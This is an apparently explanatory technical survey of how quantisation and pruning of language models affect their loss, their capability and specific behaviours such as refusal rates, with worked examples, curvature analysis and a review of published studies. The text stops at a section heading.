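# Whether Compressed Language Models Keep Their Specific Behaviours

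## What compression changes, and what it means to keep a behaviour

A large language model produces text using billions of stored numbers called weights. Compression changes these weights after training so that the model needs less memory and computing power. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each one takes up fewer bits. Pruning sets some of them to zero, or removes whole units or layers. For example, at the usual 16 bits per weight, the larger of the two open models OpenAI released in August 2025 would take up about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a version with most weights at about 4 bits, which fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

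Most people who use an open model therefore use a compressed copy. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), a study of stereotypes in compressed models, notes that this copy is often 3 to 14 times smaller than the version the developer tested. According to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), people usually assume that the copy can stand in for the original if it keeps its accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. But MMLU scores don't measure which requests a model refuses, or how often it produces stereotypes or falsehoods.

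### From weights to words

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by its weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Compression changes the weights and therefore the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the output changes only when a different token becomes the most probable, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token.

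An example layer has four weights: 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.44. Four bits can encode 16 integers, and a common scheme uses the 15 from −7 to 7. It maps the weight largest in magnitude, −0.44, to −7, so the step between neighbouring values is 0.44/7 ≈ 0.0629. Dividing each weight by the step and rounding gives 5, −2, 1 and −7. The file stores these integers and one copy of the step, and multiplying each integer by the step gives the second row of the table. At 2 bits, the same scheme has only −1, 0 and 1. Pruning the smaller half of the weights deletes −0.12 and 0.07 and leaves the other two unchanged.

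| | Weights | Output, inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 | Output, inputs 1, 10, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31, −0.12, 0.07, −0.44 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
| 4 bits | 0.314, −0.126, 0.063, −0.44 | −0.19 | −1.32 |
| 2 bits | 0.44, 0, 0, −0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Half pruned | 0.31, 0, 0, −0.44 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The output is the sum of each weight times its input. Pruning looks tolerable when the inputs are equal, but if the second input is usually ten times as large as the others, zeroing its small weight of −0.12 loses about nine tenths of the output. Many methods therefore first run the model on calibration data, a sample of text used to find which errors matter.

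### The methods in use

Eight names come up again and again in the research on compressed models.

- GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a column at a time and adjusts the columns still to come, so that the layer's outputs on the calibration data change as little as possible. *QuantForge* (2026) gives the objective in full.
- AWQ, in the description of *MX+* (2025), scales up the important weight channels before rounding, which protects them.
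- NF4 is a 4-bit format whose 16 levels sit close together near zero, where most weights lie, and further apart towards the ends. It needs no calibration data.
- LLM.int8() multiplies in 8 bits but keeps the few input dimensions with extreme values at 16.
- GGUF is a family of file formats for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. One GGUF file can mix several kinds of rounding.
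- Magnitude pruning zeroes the smallest weights, as in the example above.
- Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, and zeroes the weights with the lowest products.
- SparseGPT zeroes weights and then adjusts the survivors to make up for the loss, much as GPTQ does with rounding.

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared seven techniques in *UNICOMP*, using what they regard as the standard settings: GPTQ and AWQ with 4-bit weights, and Wanda and SparseGPT with half of the weights removed. Papers write the first setting as W4A16, meaning 4 bits for weights and 16 for activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes three versions of the largest model that share the same 4-bit weights and differ only in their activations. Reducing the activations to 4 bits as well lowers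 the mean score on three benchmarks by 0.74 points. Ferrara adds that two identical files can compute at different precision, because the software that serves them also affects how the multiplication runs.

Von Rad and colleagues also test distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This involves new training, often on a large scale, so it differs from rounding or deleting the weights of a finished model.

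### When there is no 16-bit original

Some developers now apply the rounding during training, which changes the comparisons that researchers can make. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) defines low-precision training as using narrower number formats during pretraining for the weights, activations and gradients (the corrections computed at each training step). In quantisation-aware training, a milder variant, the optimiser keeps a precise master copy of the weights, but the model runs on a rounded copy so that training can adapt to the rounding.

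OpenAI took this second route with gpt-oss. Both models are mixtures of experts, meaning that each layer holds many small sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The experts hold more than 90% of the weights. OpenAI did the post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, with the experts already in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. The model card lists one checkpoint size per model, for that rounded version.

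DeepSeek took the same approach in 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the optimiser kept 32-bit master weights during post-training, but the model used true 4-bit experts when generating text for reinforcement learning, so that it would behave like the deployed model. SemiAnalysis lists the base checkpoints, from before post-training, as a mixture built around 8-bit numbers, so there appears to be no 16-bit version from that stage either.

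Kimi K3, from July 2026, is a similar case. Kimi (2026) announced quantisation-aware training from supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, onward. On developer Moonshot AI's download page for the model, a user asked when a 16-bit version would come, and another replied that none exists because the model is "natively trained in MXFP4". That seems slightly too strong, because according to the passage of the technical report that users quote there, the rounding began with post-training and covered only the experts. A more precise pretrained model may well have existed inside the company. It would be of limited use as a reference, though, because developers teach a model to refuse during post-training, as OpenAI describes for gpt-oss, and K3 went through all of its post-training with rounded experts.

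When a developer releases no 16-bit version of a model, outsiders cannot test whether 4-bit rounding changed a behaviour. They can only treat the release as the original and study further compression. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) does this with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compressing most of the experts to 2 or 3 bits and comparing the layers with those of the released 4-bit experts. Many developers still publish a 16-bit model. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) lists 16-bit checkpoints alongside 8-, 6-, 4- and 3-bit versions, and *K2-Horizon* has a 16-bit original beside its compressed versions. Ferrara's two main test models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, also have 16-bit originals.

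### Why a "2-bit" file holds more than 2 bits

Recovering a weight from its rounded value requires the step, which also has to be stored. If each group of four weights in the worked example had its own 16-bit step, that would add 4 bits per weight and double the size of the file. Practical formats that count as "4-bit" reduce this overhead by sharing one step, or scale, across more weights. In MXFP4, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, which makes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight, the figure that OpenAI gives. The method in *ApexQuant* (2026) stores one 16-bit scale per 512 weights and uses 4.03 bits per weight, while a competing method with groups of 64 uses 4.50.

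Most compressed files also keep some parts of the model at higher precision, so the accurate measure is the effective number of bits per weight, which is the total size of the stored weights in bits divided by the number of weights. The larger gpt-oss model stores 116.83 billion weights in 60.8 GiB, or about 4.5 bits per weight. The smaller one stores 20.91 billion in 12.8 GiB, or about 5.3. Both figures are consistent with everything outside the experts staying at 16 bits. Those parts make up about 2% of the larger model and 9% of the smaller, which is why the smaller one has the higher average.

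Ferrara measured bits per weight from the files of several GGUF builds. Two builds with the same 2-bit label, UD-IQ2_XXS, averaged 2.79 bits per weight for Qwen3.6-27B and 2.22 for Gemma-4-31B. One such build stores most of its feed-forward weights at 2.14 bits, its attention weights at 3.55 and its output layer at 4.53, and uses nine kinds of rounding in all. A study that groups models by label would put the Qwen and Gemma builds together, although the Qwen build has a quarter more bits per weight.

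Builds of the same model at the same nominal precision can differ in quality. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small models can still define words after compression. At a popular 4-bit setting, Q4_K_M, every build of a model with a billion weights or more kept its definitions, except for one build of Llama-3.2-1B by the company Unsloth, which lost 5%. It is therefore better to validate the particular file than to rely on its label. "Compressed checkpoint" is best read as a single file, produced in a particular way.

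### Capability, fidelity and behaviour

Calling a compressed checkpoint "still the same" as the original model could mean at least three things, and people often give evidence for one as if it settled another.

People who use a compressed model may want to know whether it is as capable as the original. This is a question about function, and the usual evidence is accuracy on a benchmark or perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a test text. Evaluators score each model separately and then compare the two scores.

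Fidelity is how closely a compressed checkpoint's outputs match the original model's. It does not depend on whether those outputs are correct, so a checkpoint that corrects one of the original's mistakes has lost fidelity. Researchers measure it by running both models on the same text. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) uses two common measures. The first is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The second is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first.

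Dutta and colleagues make this distinction between "capability" and "distance" metrics, and argue that distance suits compression better because a compressed model is meant to replace the original without anyone noticing. Capability scores can also mislead. *REAL-Q* (2026) observes that a post-trained model does not start at the best possible accuracy or perplexity, so a random change may improve either measure. A checkpoint that beats its original on a benchmark may simply have drifted. Distance metrics also separate methods that look alike on perplexity. In *ApexQuant*'s comparison of 4-bit methods, perplexity varied by 8% between them and KL divergence by a factor of 3.5.

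The remaining question is whether the checkpoint shows a given tendency as often as the original did. For this one needs a definition of a behaviour, and a workable one has two ingredients: a distribution $D$ of prompts and a set $B$ of outputs that count. The behaviour of a model $M$ is then the probability that its output falls in $B$, averaged over the prompts:

$$b(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,P_M(y \in B \mid x)\,\big]$$

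Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's whole answer. If $D$ is a collection of harmful requests and $B$ contains every answer that counts as a refusal, $b(M)$ is the refusal rate. If $B$ stays the same but $D$ contains harmless requests, $b(M)$ is the rate of needless refusals, which is a separate behaviour and can change in the opposite direction. Under greedy decoding each prompt has one fixed answer, so each probability is 0 or 1 and $b(M)$ is the share of prompts that trigger the behaviour.

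Accuracy also fits this formula, with $D$ as a set of exam questions and $B$ as the correct answers to each. Function and behaviour therefore have the same mathematical form, but they are averages over different prompts and outputs, so a steady accuracy does not guarantee a steady refusal rate. Fidelity is a stronger condition. If two models assign the same probabilities to every answer on every prompt in $D$, then every behaviour on $D$ keeps its rate, whatever $B$ is. But people tend to measure fidelity on other text. *Shifter Quantization*, for example, follows the standard llama.cpp procedure and uses 147,900 next-token predictions on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A low divergence there shows that the checkpoint predicts encyclopaedic prose much as the original model does, but it is only indirect evidence of how the checkpoint responds to a request for a poison.

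A model's responses can also change a good deal while the overall rate stays the same. The table below shows how two models respond to the same ten exam questions and the same ten harmful requests.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, original | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 7 |
| Correct, compressed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | 7 |
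| Refuses, original | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 8 |
| Refuses, compressed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | 8 |

Both models get seven of the ten questions right, but items 6 and 7 have gone from right to wrong and items 8 and 9 from wrong to right. These four flips give a churn of 40% and a net change of zero. Dutta and colleagues found this pattern in real compressed models, where answers changed in both directions while accuracy barely changed.

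Similarly, both models refuse eight requests out of ten, so by the definition above the compressed checkpoint has kept the refusal behaviour. But it now answers requests 7 and 8, which the original refused, and refuses requests 9 and 10, which the original answered. If the first two ask for help with a poison and the other two for help with dodging a parking fine, the checkpoint is more dangerous even though its refusal rate is unchanged. The definition captures this change if $D$ is narrowed to requests 7 and 8, where the refusal rate drops from 100% to zero. A claim that a behaviour survived compression should therefore specify $D$ and, where single prompts matter, report the number of changes in each direction alongside the rate.

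## How the loss landscape sets the general damage

Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample of text. It depends on all the weights, so researchers picture it as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height there. A trained model sits near the bottom of a valley. Compression moves it a short distance away, usually uphill, and this rise in loss is the general damage.

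### Distance and curvature

Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $d$ the list of changes that compression makes to them. For small changes, a Taylor expansion of the loss $L$ gives

$$L(\theta + d) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

The gradient $g$ contains the slope of the loss along each weight. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change as the weights move. After long training little slope remains, so $g$ is close to zero and the middle term nearly vanishes. That leaves

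$$L(\theta + d) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert d \rVert^2\, \kappa(d)$$

where $\lVert d \rVert$ is the distance moved and $\kappa(d) = d^\top H d / \lVert d \rVert^2$ is the curvature in that direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply this expansion to any later change to a model, including fine-tuning and quantisation.

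Damage grows with the square of the distance, so it rises quickly as bits are removed. In the rounding scheme of the previous section, the step between neighbouring values is a seventh of the largest weight at 4 bits and a third of it at 3 bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 therefore makes the step 2.3 times as wide and the expected damage about 5.4 times as large.

Pruning sets a weight $w_i$ to zero, which changes it by $-w_i$. If we ignore interactions between weights, this raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2$. Deleting a small weight can therefore raise the loss substantially if the loss curves steeply along it. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, uses this formula, and *SAFE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as pruning with a diagonal Hessian.

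Dropping the gradient term is safest for a model fresh from pretraining. A post-trained model's loss on ordinary text can have a nonzero gradient, so $g^\top d$ can be negative and a random change can improve perplexity, as the previous section noted.

### The same distance at two prices

Suppose two weights feed into the same sum, and that moving them by $x$ and $y$ raises the loss by $25(x+y)^2 + 0.25(x-y)^2$. The Hessian is then

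$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

If rounding moves both weights up by 0.1, the loss rises by 1.0. If it moves one up by 0.1 and the other down by 0.1, the two errors cancel in the sum and the loss rises by only 0.01. The total distance moved is 0.14 in both cases, but the first move raises the loss a hundred times as much as the second. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the first move multiplies it by 2.7 and the second raises it by 1%.

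"Sharpness" can refer to any of several numbers that summarise this curvature.

| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of $H$ | Curvature in the steepest direction | 100 |
| Trace of $H$ | Sum of the curvatures in all perpendicular directions | 101, or 50.5 per weight |
| Worst rise within a radius | Largest increase in loss from a move of at most that length | 1.0 for a radius of 0.14 |
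| Directional curvature $\kappa(d)$ | Curvature along one particular change | 100 or 1 for the two moves above |

The trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights is the average curvature over random directions. It would predict the damage well if rounding errors were pure noise. The largest eigenvalue and the worst rise in loss instead measure the effect of the most harmful change to the weights.

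Plain rounding ignores the loss, so its errors look somewhat like random noise, although the weights fully determine them. GPTQ chooses errors that partly cancel on its calibration data, which steers them towards directions that raise the loss less. Directional curvature therefore matches compression best, because it is measured along the actual error. But calculating it requires the compressed weights, and anyone who has those can measure the loss directly. For a forecast made before compression, the trace seems the better guide, since no ordinary method is designed to find the steepest direction.

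### How to train a model into a flat region

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method from 2021 that looks for flat regions directly. An ordinary optimiser lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM tries to lower the worst loss within a radius $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

Searching the whole neighbourhood at every step would take far too much computation, so SAM approximates the search by doing the following for each batch of training text.

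1. It computes the gradient $g$ at the current weights.
2. It moves the weights temporarily uphill by $\epsilon = \rho\, g / \lVert g \rVert$. As Lee and colleagues show in their derivation, this would be the highest point within the radius if the loss nearby were a tilted plane.
3. It computes a second gradient at this higher point.
4. It goes back to the original weights and takes a normal downhill step using the second gradient.

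SAM ignores how $\epsilon$ changes with $\theta$, which an exact calculation would include. To a first approximation, the second gradient is the gradient of $L + \rho \lVert g \rVert$, so each step reduces the slope on the batch as well as the loss. Even when the average gradient is near zero, the gradients on individual batches still move the weights, and these gradients are larger in a sharp valley than in a flat one. Each step needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

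A high learning rate has a similar effect without extra computation. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ turns a displacement $x$ from the valley floor into $(1 - \eta\lambda)x$. If $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, every step overshoots by more than the last and the model leaves the valley. At a curvature of 100, for example, any learning rate above 0.02 is too high. The largest eigenvalue therefore tends to hover around $2/\eta$, which is known as the edge of stability. Annealing, which gradually lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, raises this limit and lets the model settle into sharper valleys. Practical optimisers such as AdamW rescale the step for each weight, so the exact limit is different for them.

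### From BERT to OLMo

*Train Flat, Then Compress* (Na, Mehta and Strubell, 2022) tested whether flatter models compress better. The study used BERT, an older type of language model that learns by filling in masked words, and fine-tuned it on text classification and question answering with either SAM or the standard optimiser Adam. With 90% of the weights pruned, accuracy at recognising duplicate questions was 85.4% after SAM and 83.0% after Adam, compared with 89.2% and 89.1% before pruning. Models trained with SAM also kept more of their accuracy after 8-bit quantisation. Most of the other comparisons favoured SAM too, but on a paraphrase task Adam scored a point higher under one of the pruning procedures.

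These pruning results are only loose evidence for the formula. The weights kept training between rounds of pruning, so the final score reflects both the damage from each deletion and how well the model recovered. Na and colleagues also found that the sets of weights kept when pruning with SAM tended to work better even when the final training used Adam, so part of the benefit came from which weights survived.

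Watts and colleagues studied the same question in pretraining, compressing each model once, after training. In more than 80 runs, they trained models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens. They compared SAM with AdamW, whose learning rate they tuned for the lowest loss before compression. For the 60-million-weight model at 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantisation raised the loss by 0.14 after AdamW and by 0.08 after SAM. At the largest token budgets, the loss rose two to three times as much after AdamW as after SAM.

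The learning rate alone also made a large difference. Damage from 4-bit rounding kept shrinking as the peak rate rose, up to the highest rate tested, which was ten times the rate that gave the best original model. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss before compression, but annealing over the last 10% gave a lower loss afterwards. A developer who picks these settings based only on the original model will therefore tend to pick ones that quantise worse.

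Watts and colleagues then tried SAM on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. To save compute, they used SAM only for a final phase of 50 billion tokens, and compared the result with a model trained with AdamW for the same phase. They quantised both models to 4 bits with NF4 and scored them on ten benchmarks.

| | AdamW, original | AdamW, 4 bits | SAM, original | SAM, 4 bits |
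|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| MMLU | 44.3 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| Average without GSM8K | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

The compressed SAM model scored 2.6 points below the original AdamW model's 43.2, and the compressed AdamW model scored 4.3 points below it. The paper's headline figure of 40% less forgetting comes from this comparison. But GSM8K accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the two compressed models. On the other nine benchmarks, measured the same way, SAM reduced the loss by only about 17%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one quantisation method.

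Flatness is also a less certain explanation for the improvement. Watts and colleagues checked the quadratic formula on 60-million-weight models they had fine-tuned on code. The formula usually predicted a larger rise in loss than they observed, and it became less accurate as the pretraining budget grew. They tested it only on fine-tuning updates, which may not point in the same directions as rounding errors. A separate test with random noise does support the general idea, since SAM models degraded less there too.

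### Whether longer training makes quantisation harder

In 2024, two groups concluded that a model becomes harder to quantise the more text it has trained on. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and fitted the rise in loss after quantisation with

$$\delta = C\, \frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\, e^{-P/\gamma}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of weights, $P$ the number of bits, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants. The two exponents came out similar, so the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per weight. The exponential in $P$ has the shape that the quadratic picture would lead one to expect: each extra bit roughly halves the rounding step and so quarters the squared error.

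According to this law, past a certain point more training makes the quantised model worse, even though the original continues to improve. Reaching that point at 8 bits would take an unrealistic amount of data. For models trained on far more than a thousand tokens per weight, Kumar and colleagues expect the effect to become noticeable at around 5 bits. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same trend for Pythia, a family of open models with many saved training checkpoints. It suggests that the weights vary only within a narrow range late in training, and coarse rounding pushes them out of it.

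Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both groups mostly measured the effect of the learning rate. They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts, covering models of up to 32 billion weights trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. Their clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, because its learning rate stayed constant for most of the run. After an early rise, its quantisation error barely changed over trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall.

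They also trained their own 160-million-weight models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After annealing, all had similar quantisation errors. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the original cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the damage again grew with the number of tokens. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, the damage grew more slowly for a 70-million-weight model and not at all for the 160-million-weight one.

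Kumar and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They tried a linear decay on their 30-million-weight model and still saw the damage increase with data. However, a linear decay lowers the learning rate throughout the run, so it separates the two causes less cleanly than a long constant phase does. The evidence from SmolLM3 is harder to dismiss because the model had seen more than 3,000 tokens per weight by the end of its constant phase.

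The dispute matters less for someone choosing a model to compress, because long training and low learning rates usually come together. Watts and colleagues saw 4-bit damage grow with the token budget in their AdamW runs. But their longer runs also used lower peak learning rates, from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens down to 0.0003 at 192 billion, because those settings gave the best models before compression. A heavily trained model may well be fragile, but probably more because of its learning rate schedule than because of the amount of text.

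Curvature measurements fit this account. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 160-million-weight model, the trace of the Hessian stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when it fell, much like the quantisation error. The largest eigenvalue also rose early in the constant phase, when the damage was growing only slightly, which is another reason to prefer the trace. Their comparison of learning rates also separates the effect of distance from that of curvature. Models trained at higher rates ended up further from their quantised copies but lost less because the surrounding landscape was flatter. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues treat the link between curvature and damage as a hypothesis, since nobody has shown that one causes the other in training runs of this kind.

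A model's sensitivity to quantisation continues to change after pretraining. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts made 3-bit quantisation less harmful, but a later phase of training on reasoning made it much more harmful. Fine-tuning on instructions and then on preferences reduced the damage again. The released SmolLM3 is a weighted average of two checkpoints and loses less to quantisation than either. A base model's sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to the sensitivity of the assistant built from it.

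### Counting flat directions

The Hessian does not fully describe the loss around the trained weights, because large networks contain many directions in which the loss stays constant or rises much more slowly than a quadratic. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with such models, measures the volume of the region around the trained weights in which the loss rises by less than some tolerance $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

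With two weights and a loss shaped like an ordinary bowl, the region within the tolerance is an ellipse. Cutting $\epsilon$ to a quarter cuts the ellipse's area to a quarter, so $\lambda = 1$. If one of the weights has no effect on the loss, the region is a long strip, and the same cut halves its area, so $\lambda = 1/2$. In general, a bowl in $N$ dimensions has $\lambda = N/2$, and flat directions lower $\lambda$.

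Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this exponent to quantisation. Rounding divides the space of weights into small cells, and the model survives if the cell around its weights fits inside the low-loss region. A roomier region allows larger cells and so fewer bits. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the number of bits needed per weight is

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

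On this account, flat directions matter more than the exact curvature of the others. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. For each training checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. They estimated the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained values, favouring those with low loss, and measuring the average rise in loss. Over much of training, the number of levels needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

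That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits, and any two measures that rise steadily during training, as these do, would correlate. A loss increase of 0.5 is also large. It raises perplexity by about 65%, which few people would accept in a model they meant to use. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true coefficients. Still, checkpoints with higher estimates were also harder to compress with other methods, including factorisation, which replaces a weight matrix with smaller ones.

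### What the landscape leaves out

An old objection is that sharpness depends on how one writes down the weights. Watts and colleagues cite Dinh and colleagues (2017) for it. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, give an example using ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If one multiplies the weights of a ReLU layer by 10 and divides those of the next layer by 10, the network computes exactly the same outputs. But the curvature falls by a factor of 100 along the first layer's weights and rises by the same factor along the second layer's. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have very different Hessians.

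For quantisation, much of this problem cancels out. The rounding step is proportional to the largest weight in the layer or group, so multiplying a layer by 10 makes its rounding errors 10 times as large. The squared error grows by a factor of 100 and the curvature shrinks by the same factor, so the damage stays the same. The useful quantity is therefore curvature relative to the size of the weights. Cheng and colleagues use a measure of this kind, an adaptive Hessian that scales each row and column by the size of the corresponding weight. They caution that rescaling is only one of many ways to rewrite a network without changing what it computes. Raw eigenvalues or traces from two models are therefore weak evidence about which will compress better.

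The quadratic formula is also accurate only for small changes to the weights, and low-bit rounding can be a large change. In the previous section's example, 2-bit rounding set two of the four weights to zero. Urdshals and colleagues found that as they removed rounding levels, the Pythia models' loss curves bent where the loss had risen by around 0.5. Beyond such a bend, curvature at the starting weights is of little use for predicting the loss. Cheng and colleagues studied the gap between training and test loss, and found that measures based on larger changes to the weights often explained the gap where curvature at a single point failed. For very low bit widths, adding noise of the expected size and measuring the loss is safer than relying on the Hessian.

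All these results also concern general performance, measured as average loss on ordinary text or as scores on capability benchmarks. Even general performance fell unevenly, as the same 4-bit rounding halved the GSM8K score of the AdamW version of OLMo-2-1B but lowered its MMLU score by about a twentieth. A Hessian computed on web text describes the curvature of the loss on that text, and a behaviour such as refusal has a different loss landscape.

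## Why a behaviour can change while the loss does not

Compression starts from weights where the average loss is nearly flat, so a small change to the weights raises it only slightly. The refusal rate need not be flat there, so a change that hardly affects the loss can still alter how often the model refuses. This follows from applying the previous section's Taylor expansion to a behaviour instead of the average loss. The experiments described later test parts of this argument, but by adding noise to models or fine-tuning them, not by compressing them.

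### The slope of a behaviour

Take a prompt that a model either refuses or answers, and let $p$ be the probability that it refuses. The derivation is simplest in log-odds, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero when $p$ is 50%, positive when refusal is more likely and negative when it is less likely. If compression changes the weights by a small amount $d$, then

$$z(\theta + d) \approx z(\theta) + h^\top d$$

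where the gradient $h$ contains the slope of the log-odds along each weight. For the general loss, training brings the matching term close to zero.

Training does not remove $h$ in the same way. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the responses to prompts like this one in the training text are refusals. The prompt then adds $(p - q)\,h$ to the gradient of the loss. Training can bring this product to zero by moving $p$ to $q$, without shrinking $h$. If $h$ were zero, fine-tuning could not begin to change the refusal rate.

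The loss therefore rises roughly with the square of the compression error, while the log-odds of the behaviour shift roughly in proportion to the error. Halving the error cuts the rise in loss to about a quarter but only halves the shift in log-odds.

Compression can shift a behaviour in either direction. If the errors in the weights are independent, average zero and have standard deviation $s$, then the shift $h^\top d$ also averages zero, with standard deviation $s\lVert h \rVert$. One checkpoint may refuse more often than the original and another less often, while the loss rises by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ in both. A safety test on one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about another. These assumptions hold less well for pruning, which always moves weights towards zero, so its errors may favour one direction.

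Each prompt also has its own $h$. If the gradients for different harmful requests point in roughly the same direction, one error shifts the model's responses to all of them the same way, and the refusal rate changes. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, the model starts refusing some requests and stops refusing others, so the refusal rate changes little.

### One prompt in a thousand

Suppose one in every 1,000 prompts in a corpus calls for a refusal, and the first token of the answer decides whether the model refuses. The corpus contains a refusal for 73% of these prompts, and the model refuses at the same rate, so its log-odds of refusing are 1.0. Compression then lowers the log-odds to −0.5, and the refusal rate drops to 38%.

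On these prompts, the loss rises by the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities:

$$0.731 \ln\frac{0.731}{0.378} + 0.269 \ln\frac{0.269}{0.622} \approx 0.26 \text{ nats}$$

Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the loss rises by 0.00026 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), which raises perplexity by about 0.03%. Watts and colleagues measured a rise about 300 times as large, 0.08 nats, after quantising one of their small models to 4 bits. Even if the corpus contained a refusal every time, the average loss would rise by only 0.00066 nats.

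| Case | Log-odds | Refusal rate | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 73% | |
| Shifted down by 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.00026 |
| Shifted up by 1.5 | 2.5 | 92% | 0.00017 |
| Original with a wide margin | 6.0 | 99.8% | |
| Shifted down by 1.5 | 4.5 | 98.9% | 0.000005 |

The third row shows the equally likely error in the other direction, where the model refuses more. The loss rises there too, so a rise in loss does not show whether refusals have increased or decreased.

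The last two rows illustrate an objection to this argument. Developers train models to refuse blatant requests by a wide margin, so the same shift lowers the refusal rate by less than a percentage point. A small shift $\delta$ in log-odds changes the refusal rate $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.0025 at log-odds of 6. Moderate shifts therefore have little effect on the rates of strongly held behaviours, and the risk is greatest for prompts on which the original model was near even odds. Failures can still more than quadruple, however. Out of 10,000 requests, the model with the wide margin answers about 25 before the shift and 110 after it, which matters if someone can send the same request many times.

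The example also counts only the refusal prompts. An error that shifts refusal by 1.5 will usually shift other predictions as well. If every prediction in the corpus were a similar two-way choice and moved as far, the average loss would rise by about 0.2 nats, which any evaluation would pick up. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the shift to expect from a known rise in loss, $\Delta L$:

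$$\delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,\Delta L}{p(1-p)}}$$

For a rise in loss of 0.02 nats, or 2% in perplexity, this gives a typical shift of 0.45 in the log-odds of refusal. That would lower a refusal rate of 73% to 63% or raise it to 81%. A much larger shift with the same rise in loss would need a further cause. The log-odds of refusal might be more sensitive to changes in the weights than ordinary predictions are, or the compression method might preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary text better than on harmful requests.

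### Capability and safety basins

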